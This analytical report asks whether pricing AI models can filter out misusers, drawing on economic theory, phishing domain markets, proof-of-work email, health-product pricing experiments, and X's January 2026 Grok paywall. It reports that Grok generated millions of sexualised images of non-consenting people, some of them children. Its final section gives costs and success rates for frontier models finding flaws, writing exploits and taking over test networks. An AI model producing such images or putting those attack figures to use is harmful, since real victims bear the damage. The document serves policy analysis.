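*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller can earn the most when a buyer will go on to harm others. The motivating case was Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up, when several countries wanted nuclear material or whole weapons. A buyer bids according to what the weapon is worth to itself, regardless of the harm to others, so the seller can learn about that harm only to the extent that it correlates with the buyer's value.

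In one version of the model, harm is a function of value, as h(v) is here. The seller then sells only if the top bidder's value, minus an allowance for what the bidder can keep secret, is at least as large as the total harm to the others. If the harm is great enough, the seller earns most by selling to nobody and collecting payments from those who feared a sale. Ukraine received large payments from the United States and Russia as it gave up its nuclear arsenal. The seller takes harm into account because the potential victims can pay the seller. Most victims of AI misuse don't know in advance that they will be victims, so they can't pay a developer to withhold an AI model.

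Insecure household devices are closer to AI in that their victims are usually neither the buyer nor the seller. For example, hackers have taken over internet-connected cameras and used them to knock websites offline. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues, 2019) assumes that how much people value such a device is unrelated to how well they can secure it, which makes h(v) flat. In its model, if owners face no fine for a hacked device, the proportion of devices hacked is the same at every price. A higher price reduces harm only by reducing sales, much as admitting customers at random would.

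Fines and built-in security do change the proportion. If all buyers are good at security, or all are bad at it, the best policy uses only one of these measures. In a mixed market, using just one still comes close to the best policy. For AI, the counterparts would be punishment for misuse and safeguards in the model. But a flat h(v) is harder to defend for AI, because a criminal may value the model for the harm it can do, while the owner of an insecure camera intends no harm.

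Ideally, each buyer would pay a tax equal to the harm they cause. Sheshinski and Green, in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, note that the best outcome generally requires different taxes for different people, and that a single tax is second best. Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, proves that two people with the same taste for a good will respond in the same way to any schedule of prices and quantities, however much their harm differs. The developer therefore can't separate the hospital from the gang, even with a long menu of fees, speeds and usage limits. Kang also finds that the loss from the best flat tax equals the variance of harm between consumers, so a uniform price does badly in a market like the invented one, where most users do no harm and ten do 1,000 units each.

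*Screening while Controlling an Externality* describes a partial exception, in which a menu of options shifts a good towards people whose use of it benefits others, even though that benefit doesn't affect how much they value the good themselves. But for two people with the same tastes to choose different options, both must be indifferent between the options and each must pick the one the seller intended for them, which a developer can't count on an extortionist to do.

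If price can't identify the harmful buyers, a regulator can still ask whether a tax works better than a limit. The 2024 paper uses the example of guns and assumes that the people who value them most also do the most harm. Under that assumption, the best policy is to ban guns for everyone if the harm is great enough, and may include a cap on how many each person can buy if it is smaller.

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) considers a regulator who knows the demand for a harmful good and the average harm it does, but not which buyers do the harm. The regulator chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If buyers who want the good more are known to do less harm, the best policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm. If they are known to do more harm, or if the regulator doesn't know, the best policy is a cap on how much each person can use. In the worst case, the heaviest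 users do all the harm, and a cap restricts them without affecting anyone who uses less than the limit. If each person buys either one unit or none, the cap becomes a ban.

A developer with good evidence that h(v) falls could rely on price instead of planning for the worst case. Without that evidence, the argument supports usage limits over a high price. A limit of 50 million tokens per customer would stop the attack that needs 100 million, provided the attacker can't open a second account, but not the one that needs 10 million.

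## What happened when other tools used by abusers became dearer or cheaper?

Few data exist on whether harm from AI models rises or falls with users' willingness to pay. But scammers also buy simpler tools, some of which vary a lot in price. Domain names, such as example.com, are the best-studied case. A phisher sets up a fake login or payment page to steal passwords and card numbers, and needs a steady supply of domain names because internet providers and mail services soon block each one.

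### What phishers pay for domain names

In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied which features of domain sellers are associated with phishing. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, funded the work. The researchers collected 534,000 web addresses that three anti-phishing lists had flagged between August 2023 and January 2024. They excluded legitimate sites that had been hacked and kept domains registered for phishing. For 14,474 of these, they knew what the seller was offering on the day of the sale. They compared this group with about 15,400 domains that were not on the blocklists they checked, and recorded 73 features, including prices, discounts, free extras and identity checks.

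Registrars, the companies that sell domains, each offer many endings (.com, .top, .shop) at different prices. One regression covered 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending and related the features of each offer to its number of phishing domains, a measure of total abuse. Another used individual domains to estimate how each feature changed the odds that a domain was malicious rather than legitimate, which reflects the mix of customers.

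| Feature of the offer | Number of phishing domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Price $1 lower | +6.6% | No clear difference |
| Discount $1 larger | +49% | +1.3% |
| Free web hosting | +88% | No clear difference |
| Programs can register domains or open accounts | +401% | No clear difference |
| Seller accepts cryptocurrency | +30% | No clear difference |
| Seller accepts bank transfers | −74% | No clear difference |
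| Seller confirms email or phone before the sale | −70% | No clear difference |
| Restrictions, such as proof of identity or local residence | −63% | −19% |

The study's regression has separate variables for price and discount, and the 49% belongs to the discount. A price that is a dollar lower goes with 6.6% more phishing domains. The report's abstract instead ties the 49% to each dollar off the registration fee, which would make phishers extremely sensitive to price. Tajalizadehkhoob's talk, also called *INFERMAL*, and the lead author's summary, the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, both list the two effects separately. The smaller figure is the better guide to an ordinary price cut. It is still sizeable, since a price $10 lower would go with nearly twice as many phishing domains.

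Discounts may matter more because they typically apply only to a new customer's first registration, not to renewals. A business will pay the full renewal rate for years, but a phisher's domain is useless within days, so the phisher never pays it. An introductory offer therefore takes a larger share off the phisher's total bill than off the business's. Free trial credits for an AI model could have the same flaw. Domain sellers do try to limit their introductory offers, and for 4,423 of the phishing domains the discount covered only one domain per customer. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that phishers get round such limits by using programs to open many accounts.

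Even so, discounts alone can't explain the 49%. If they did, a $5 discount would multiply phishing by more than seven. Registrars that discount heavily probably try to attract bulk buyers in other ways too.

The last column of the table matters most for the idea of price as a filter. Phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and honest ones $8.62, which is why ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) calls malicious buyers "highly price-sensitive". Yet once the researchers accounted for the other features, price did not clearly separate malicious domains from honest ones. One possible reason is that honest buyers like low prices about as much as phishers do. Another is that the regression on odds gives every registrar and every domain ending its own baseline. Because prices differ a good deal between endings, these baselines could absorb part of the effect of price.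 So there is fair evidence that phishing is rarer where domains cost more, but much weaker evidence that a higher price drives away a larger share of phishers than of honest customers.

The largest number in the table is for automation, which saves time rather than money. Registrars with an API for registering domains or opening accounts had about five times as many phishing domains as those without. Part of that difference may be due to size, because the regression on counts has no variable for how many domains a registrar sells, and registrars with an API presumably sell more to everybody. The figure for free web hosting is based on few cases, since only 254 of the phishing domains came from an offer that included it. Free security certificates, which also save phishers money, were associated with 81% fewer phishing domains. Lower costs can't easily explain that decrease, which suggests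 that some of the other figures reflect unmeasured differences between registrars.

Restrictions on who may register a domain did better than price on both counts, as they were associated with less phishing in total and a lower proportion of malicious customers. But they don't always work. ICANN points out that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity checks, yet .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings.

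Some phishers also paid far more than they needed to. Nearly half of the phishing domains cost $2 or less, but usps.bar cost $69, support-fb.sh cost $59.99 and dhlcenter.net cost $56. These names imitate the US postal service, Facebook and the courier DHL. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that price matters less to attackers with plenty of stolen cards or cryptocurrency. A simpler explanation is that a convincing name was worth the money, since a phisher could make many times $69 from one victim's bank details.

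### When one seller raises its price

All of these results are correlations, and they describe what a registrar offered, which may differ from what a particular customer used. A registrar that changed only its price would provide better evidence. The nearest case comes from China, where Nosyk and colleagues recount that the .cn registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements for registrants. Spam domains under .cn fell sharply, but the spammers switched to other domain endings, so the fall under .cn overstates the fall in spam. Nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to price, because the two changes came together.

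An earlier comparison they cite found 331 times more phishing domains under free domain endings than under paid ones. Introducing a charge may matter more than raising it later, which again supports a small charge more than a large one.

Cheap domains are still on sale, however. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consulting firm Interisle, reports that nearly 85 million domains with generic endings such as .com and .shop were new in 2025, and that 8.5 million of them, a tenth, were counted on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Interisle estimates, using projections, that bad actors actually bought 16.8 million, or about a fifth. The i2Coalition, an industry group, objected that the count includes uses outside ICANN's contractual definition of abuse. Interisle's side replied, in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, that this definition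 is narrow.

Domain sellers have little reason to change. *Interisle Study Presented to ICANN Government Advisory Committee* (Piscitello, 2026) reproduces testimony that describes criminals as repeat bulk buyers in a market with thin margins, and mentions one registrar where 88% of registrations were malicious. Volume discounts and rebates reward bulk buying, according to CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand*, which adds that bad actors appear to pay for many of their domains by acceptable means. So low prices attract abusers, whose purchases help keep those prices profitable. AI developers that compete for heavy users could face the same temptation, although a developer short of chips has less reason to want more volume.

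### Charging for email

Spammers depend on volume even more than phishers do. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for every message, an idea now known as proof-of-work. In their example, solving the puzzle takes ten seconds and checking the answer takes a hundredth of a second. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so the sender can't reuse an answer. A note to a friend would take ten seconds of computing, which hardly anyone would notice, but a mailing to a million people would keep one computer busy for 116 days.

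Dwork and Naor chose computing time over money because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp. Their scheme also didn't put the same burden on every sender. People could accept mail from regular correspondents without a puzzle, and an approved bulk mailer, such as a conference sending out a call for papers, could pay a fee to have its puzzles solved through a secret shortcut.

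In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists. If every message required a puzzle, the puzzle had to be easy enough for a computer to send that many, but too hard for spammers. They calculated in two ways how hard it would have to be.

The first calculation assumes that spammers pay for their own equipment. A machine cost up to $1 a day to run, and a serious spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers were paying about 0.005 cents per message, so each machine had to send 40,000 messages a day to earn $2. A puzzle that took just over two seconds to solve for each message would have prevented a machine from sending that many. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and that price could return if spam became harder to send. About three messages in 100,000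 led to a sale, so at 0.1 cents an advertiser would be paying $33 per sale. Sellers of mortgage leads, worth $50 each, could afford that, and so could sellers of fake medicine that cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95. At the higher price, a machine needs to send only 2,000 messages a day to earn $2, so each puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

The other calculation assumes that spammers use hijacked computers, as many already did. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam to 1% of email would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, so every puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes.

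Laurie and Clayton looked at a day's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to see whom these limits would affect. On a daily count, the limits would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending their usual mail. But people often send their messages in one sitting, and on an hourly count the limits would have affected between 5% and 13%. The case against proof-of-work rests largely on the hourly figures, since the daily ones look tolerable unless the few heavy senders are important businesses. Either way, the gap between honest and abusive use was a factor of four to eight, far below the factor of thousands that Laurie and Clayton had hoped for.

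Charging money would have had a similar problem. In slides for the same work, Laurie and Clayton put the cost of one cent per email at $91 billion a year. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Postage isn't a pure loss, because somebody receives the money, but honest senders would have faced a very large bill. Spammers and the merchants they advertised for took in only about $200 million a year worldwide, so spam did about $100 of damage in America alone for every dollar it earned. Abuse that earns so little ought to be easy to price out, but everybody else used email too and would have had to pay the same charge.

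### Charging strangers more

Adam Back, who had independently invented a proof-of-work scheme called hashcash, objected that the calculation ignored a variant in which people compute a proof only when they first write to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that the paper was meant to test proof-of-work on its own, and that such variants might change the figures but added many complications. By then Back was using hashcash for a narrower purpose, to stop spam filters from rejecting honest mail, and did not require it of every sender.

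In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu agreed that giving every sender the same puzzle fails, and simulated a system that gives a hard puzzle to new senders and anyone caught spamming, and an easy one to senders with a clean record. If a filter judges 99% of messages correctly, a spammer spends an average of 349 seconds on each message and an honest sender spends 52, which still allows the honest sender over 1,600 messages a day.

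Liu's system identifies spammers with a filter, not by their willingness to solve puzzles, and then uses the puzzle to punish them. Starting every sender with a hard puzzle made sense for email because, by one company's count, more than 95% of messages from previously unseen internet addresses were malicious. Starting every customer at a high price might not make sense for AI, since most new customers of an AI developer are surely honest. Liu also assumed that everyone would adopt the system at once, which rarely happens. A review on CircleID, a website about the internet industry, reports that Dwork herself came to agree that hijacked machines had made proof-of-work unusable.

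### Why volume matters

Small charges can make a high-volume business unprofitable. In Laurie and Clayton's example, a spammer with 100 machines sends four million messages a day and takes in $200. A charge of 0.1 cents per message would come to $4,000 a day, twenty times the revenue. The same charge would come to only two cents for a fraudster who writes to twenty company accountants, hoping one will pay a false invoice.

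The same holds for domains. A phisher who uses 1,000 domains a month would pay $5,000 more a month if the price of each rose by $5, while the buyer of usps.bar would hardly notice. Higher prices therefore work best against abuse that needs many units and earns little from each, such as the mailbox searches that a high token price could limit.

Laurie and Clayton expected that, even within bulk abuse, only the least profitable spam would disappear at first, and that the remaining spammers could pass some of the cost on to advertisers. Spammers who solve puzzles on hijacked machines pay nothing for the computation, however much they send.

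### Does a price select people who will use a product properly?

Development economists have tested self-selection more directly, by setting the prices of health products at random to see whether charging keeps them away from people who would waste them. Waste is much milder than misuse, but in both cases the seller can't see what a buyer intends to do.

In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2007), Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sent marketers to about 1,000 households in Lusaka, Zambia, to sell bottles of Clorin, a bleach that makes water safe to drink. The marketers offered each household a bottle at a randomly chosen price between 300 and 800 kwacha (800 kwacha was worth about 25 US cents). Households that agreed to buy then received a surprise discount, also chosen at random, which often made the bottle free. Two weeks later, a survey team asked the households about Clorin and tested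 their water for chlorine.

The surprise discount let the researchers test two explanations separately. If people use Clorin more because they have paid for it, use should depend on the final price, but if a high price selects people who were going to use it anyway, use should depend on the price they first agreed to. The researchers found clear evidence of selection and no consistent evidence that paying more increases use. Some simple calculations also suggested that willingness to pay predicted use better than everything the researchers had learned about the household beforehand. This supports the theory behind a high launch price, because it shows that a price can reveal private information that a seller would struggle to get by asking.

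However, the higher price also deterred some households that would have used the product. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* reports that a 10% higher price cut sales by about 6.7% and raised use among the remaining buyers by 4%. Together, these figures imply that roughly 3% fewer households had treated water.

*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) found no such selection in Kenya. The study randomised the price of mosquito nets for pregnant women across 16 clinics, from free to 60 cents, with four more clinics for comparison. At 60 cents, still a 90% subsidy, the share of women who took a net was 60 percentage points lower than when nets were free. Women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who got them free. They were also no more anaemic than other patients; more anaemia would have suggested that they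 had more malaria and needed the nets more. The estimates of use are imprecise because so few women bought nets at the higher prices, but the fall in demand is clear.

One likely reason for the difference is that Clorin was cheap even by local standards, so a household's decision to buy it mostly reflected how much it wanted the product. Cohen and Dupas think that many of the women in their experiment lacked cash or credit, in which case the buyers were those who had 60 cents to spare. Another possible reason is that charging for nets could prevent little waste, since over 90% of the women kept theirs whether or not they had paid, while bleach has an obvious second use in cleaning the house.

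A later experiment with clean-water technology in Ghana gives some support to the Zambian result. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras, in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay*, found that children initially had a third less diarrhoea, regardless of how much their parents had been willing to pay. After a year, use had fallen most in the households that valued the product least, and the long-run effect on health was negative in households with below-median willingness to pay. The initial results alone would have suggested that price does not select for any particular kind of buyer, so the selection effect of a price can take a long time to appear.

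In Zambia, the price deterred people who would probably have used the bleach for cleaning, because cleaning was worth less to them than safe water was to other households. It would not have deterred someone with a more profitable use for bleach. The Kenyan result suggests a drawback of high launch prices, which may exclude hospitals and small charities that are short of cash as well as misusers who are.

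## What happened when an AI image tool was put behind a paywall?

In January 2026, X began charging for an AI image tool that people were using to digitally undress strangers. Unlike the researchers in Zambia and Kenya, X did not set out to measure anything, and it made several changes within a week. This is still probably the best-documented case of a company starting to charge for an AI tool that people were already abusing.

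### The surge

Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes the chatbot Grok. Users can tag Grok's account in a reply, and it answers publicly in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask to see the person in a bikini, for free up to a daily limit.

Use of Grok rose sharply after Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

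Two estimates of the abuse appeared later that month. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online hate, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. About 65% of the sample met this definition, which implies that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

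Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, reached a lower figure. They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, and another to judge whether those images were sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

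Part of the gap comes from counting only women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. Of the people shown there in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, 81% appeared to be women. If the same proportion held for the 3 million, about 2.4 million would show women. The rest of the gap presumably reflects a stricter definition of sexual.

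Sampling error affects these estimates much less than definitions do. With a random sample of 20,000, the 65% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, although the estimate for children could reasonably be from 19,000 to 28,000. A bigger limitation is that the Center did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine who had consented, as Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some images may have shown people who had asked for them. Both estimates stop on 8 January, just as the paywall arrived, so they measure the problem before the paywall but not whether charging reduced it.

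### What changed between 9 and 14 January

On 9 January (8 January by some American accounts), Grok began telling users that only subscribers, who paid $8 a month, could generate and edit images. The same day, Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes compared with a few days earlier. This is the clearest evidence of the paywall's own effect, because X had not yet announced any other restriction. Conger and colleagues also wrote that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but neither source gave a figure.

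AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) allows a rough guess at how far output fell. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If existing subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had signed up, output would have fallen by 78%. A fall of that size from the peak of the surge would have left about 108,000 images a day, three times the average before Musk's post.

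The content of the images also changed. In late December, 53% showed people in minimal attire, but AI Forensics found that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. In principle, the paywall alone could have caused this drop. If the share among subscribers had always been 10%, it would have had to be about 65% among free users to produce the overall 53%, and removing free users would have left only the subscribers' 10%.

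But there is better evidence for another explanation, that Grok had started refusing subscribers too. CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026), a CNN report from 14 January, cites findings by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. Copyleaks found that Grok was answering fewer image requests, even from premium users, and sometimes described a scene instead of drawing it or returned a toned-down picture. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom many users had targeted, also told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The AI Forensics brief does not split the minimal-attire figures by type of user. A split for 10 and 11 January, for example, would show whether subscribers had behaved better all along.

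X announced on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* notes that the block covered all users, including premium subscribers. The paywall therefore operated for about five days without this block, and for a shorter time without tighter safeguards.

### Abuse after both restrictions

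The largest academic study covers a later period. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly requested, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations analysed. In all but 57 of the confirmed cases, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone other than themselves.

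It is tempting to set this 3% beside the earlier 65% and conclude that the restrictions worked, but the studies counted different things.

| Period | Who measured | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | Bouchaud | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December – 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
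| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Anyone in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| 19 February – 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled | About 3% (of conversations) |

Only the first and fourth rows use the same measure. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions and state that they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

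Their data do suggest that people were making far fewer images of any kind. Grok produced an image in about 2.5% of the conversations they collected, while Bouchaud estimates that in late December at least a quarter of the messages tagging Grok asked for one. The tenfold drop is only approximate because it compares requests with finished images. It also reflects everything that happened in between, including the block and probably some loss of novelty.

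### Four effects of one paywall

The paywall put a price on images, linked them to a payment, stopped free users from generating them in public replies and left other ways of making them free. Any of these could have changed how many abusive images appeared on X.

Only people without a subscription had to decide whether the tool was worth $8. Existing subscribers had already paid that for other features, so abusing the tool cost them nothing extra. X has not published the most useful data, which would be how many non-subscribers signed up after Grok refused them and what they then made.

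Payment also makes users easier to trace, though this depends more on how they pay than on how much; an anonymous prepaid card would identify nobody. *Grok’d*, from the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), argues that having to give billing details makes it harder to open several accounts or return after a ban. X accepts some payments in cryptocurrency, which makes users harder to identify, though CIR thinks even this is an added obstacle for casual users. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, was less convinced, telling Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods.

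Even accurate billing details deter only people who expect someone to use them. CIR looked at the 20 most prolific accounts in its data from 7 January, before the paywall, and found at least a rough location for 16 of them without payment records. Although a location doesn't identify a user, this suggests that X could have done more against its worst users before it charged anyone. Fontana and colleagues later found that nine users accounted for a fifth of all confirmed cases, about 34 each in their sample alone. By then, X was supposed to be accepting image requests in replies only from subscribers, so it should have had billing details for all nine.

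Losing the ability to generate images in public replies may have mattered more to free users than the $8 charge. Fontana and colleagues describe how someone making such an image used to have to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it. Grok reduced this to a single reply under the victim's post. After the paywall, free users could still make the picture elsewhere and post it by hand, but that took more effort.

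Public replies also gave other people the idea of making similar requests. CIR found that more than half of the abusive requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, much of it apparently copied and pasted. If people were copying what they saw, removing some public images would have prevented others from being made, so even a small effect of price could have grown into a large fall in the number of images. Sexualised images were already available elsewhere. Nolan cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 an hour from Grok during one day in early January, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading sites. Convenience and an audience seem to explain much of that difference.

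Other ways of using Grok stayed free. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on the day of the change that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription. According to CIR, the Grok website did not require a login. Matthews (2026) found on 15 January that free users could still alter a picture on X itself by clicking on it and choosing an edit button. The $8 therefore bought the convenience of a public reply, since users could still get images for free.

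The fall in public images therefore probably overstates the fall in abuse. Nobody has published a count of the images people made in private before and after the paywall. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content involved nudity or sexual activity. After X announced its new restrictions, nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok still sometimes made sexualised images of people after the reporters told it those people did not consent.

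The paywall very likely reduced the number of abusive images that Grok posted publicly, at least at first. But the available data don't show how much of that reduction came from people's unwillingness to pay $8, or whether abusers left at a higher rate than honest users.

### Was X selling abuse?

British ministers objected to the paywall on principle. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, accused X of "monetising abuse", according to AJ Bell's *X acting to comply with UK law, UK PM Starmer tells MPs*. The prime minister's spokesperson said X had simply turned a feature for creating unlawful images into "a premium service". The European Commission told the Associated Press that it did not want to see such images with or without a paid subscription.

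Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, also called the change "the monetisation of abuse", but granted that limiting the tool to paid users "may marginally reduce volume and improve traceability". It added that traceability is little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. In Campaign Asia, X's UK managing director said the accountability that comes with payment was in addition to the ban on such edits. That description fits the period after 14 January better than the five days before, when subscribers could still get the images.

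Refuge's concession shows that the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what the paywall was for. Reducing the number of unlawful images is an improvement, but it doesn't justify selling the rest. X could instead have filtered requests from all users, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to undress a stranger in a photo and the requests were repetitive enough for a filter to catch many of them. Kendall welcomed the change when X did block such edits for everyone (City AM, *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*).

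The case for using price is stronger when honest and harmful customers ask for the same thing, as when the hospital and the gang both look for security flaws in the same network. A developer that blocks the request loses the hospital's business as well as the gang's. The charge of monetising abuse would still apply if the developer knew a customer was a criminal and kept taking the money.

### What $8 says about a costly model

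The people who abused Grok were mostly the kind a price should deter. Many acted on impulse, and few are likely to have made money from the images. If an $8 charge had clearly failed to deter them, that would have been strong evidence against using price to filter out petty abuse. The decline on the first day at least fits the idea that price can deter such abuse, and the step from free to paid also seemed to matter for domain names.

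We can learn almost nothing from this case about higher prices, because X tried only one price. Someone who would pay $8 to humiliate an acquaintance might refuse to pay $80, or might already be paying $200 a month for an AI model they use at work. The $8 was also a flat fee. Unlike a price per token, a flat fee does nothing to limit use once a subscriber has paid it.

Two of the problems at X could easily recur with a frontier model. Existing subscribers may already have the model in their plan, and other people may get it free in an app. A developer can avoid both by charging for every use, however people access the model.

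X also started charging only after millions of people had seen what the tool could do. A high launch price applies from the first day, so fewer people would discover a model's harmful uses by playing with it or copy them from each other. An early price might therefore work better than Grok's late one did against abuse that spreads by imitation. But Grok's users had picked up a habit and faced an $8 charge, so their response is a poor guide to how a high price would affect someone who expects to make $100,000 from a ransomware attack.

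## How much would determined attackers pay, and what does an attack cost?

A criminal who expects $100,000 from a ransomware attack can afford a large token bill. Until 2026 there was little public evidence of how large that bill would be. Anthropic and the British government have since published what they spent when they had AI models find software flaws, write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and break into test networks. These are testers' costs, and the tests left out much of the work of a real attack, but they still allow rough estimates for the purchase test, in which an attacker buys access if the model adds more to the attacker's income than it costs.

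### What the tests cost

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The researchers point out that the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, even a buyer who stops at the first success pays for about 1,000 runs on average, or nearly $20,000. The search also produced several dozen less critical findings, so someone willing to settle for any of those would have paid much less.

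Exploiting a flaw that is already public can be cheaper than finding a new one. Mythos Preview turned one known Linux flaw into a working exploit in half a day for under $1,000. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues also gave the model 21 Windows security patches, each of which reveals roughly what was wrong with the old version (*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). The model wrote eight exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The researchers conclude that the main constraint on this kind of attack is now "a few thousand dollars and API access". They add that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which takes time and money.

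The most expensive results were in cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company spent roughly $100,000 and 60 hours finding an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. An improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher cost about the same. The model worked on the AES attack for about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the result was correct. Their time could easily have added tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of the tokens.

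If the same work took the same number of tokens, it would cost about a third as much at Mythos 5.2's lower price.

| Task | Reported cost | At Mythos 5.2 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Search of OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Under $6,400 |
| Search of FFmpeg (video software), several hundred runs | About $10,000 | About $3,200 |
| One exploit for a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000 | Under $320 |
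| Eight exploits from Windows patches | $15,700 | About $5,000 |
| Attack on HAWK | About $100,000 | About $32,000 |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has reported much smaller sums for single attempts. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking exercise. The average attempt cost around $10, and the most expensive cost under $60. An attempt that used the whole allowance for $60 would have cost $1.20 per million tokens, far below the list price of a top model's output. This is probably because an AI agent repeatedly rereads the same text as it works, and developers charge much less for repeated input. The earlier version of the purchase test priced every token at $50 per million, so it probably overstated the cost of attacks that use a lot of tokens.

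The same work with the security company Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which is a better measure than cost per attempt. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over a simulated company network in 3 out of 10 attempts, an average of 3.3 attempts per success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts, or 1.7 attempts per success. If attempts otherwise cost the same, Anthropic would have had to double its price to keep the cost per success unchanged.

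That network was small and weakly defended, with nobody trying to stop the intruder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every completed run. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This figure depends less on hindsight than the $50 for OpenBSD because all 12 runs succeeded, though slower runs may have cost more. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not have bought the same result at that price.

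### What attackers earn and spend

These bills are small compared with what ransomware gangs earn. Coveware, which negotiates with the gangs for victims, put the median ransom payment in the third quarter of 2025 at $140,000. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated that victims paid a total of about $814 million in 2024. One per cent of that would buy about 200 billion output tokens at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million.

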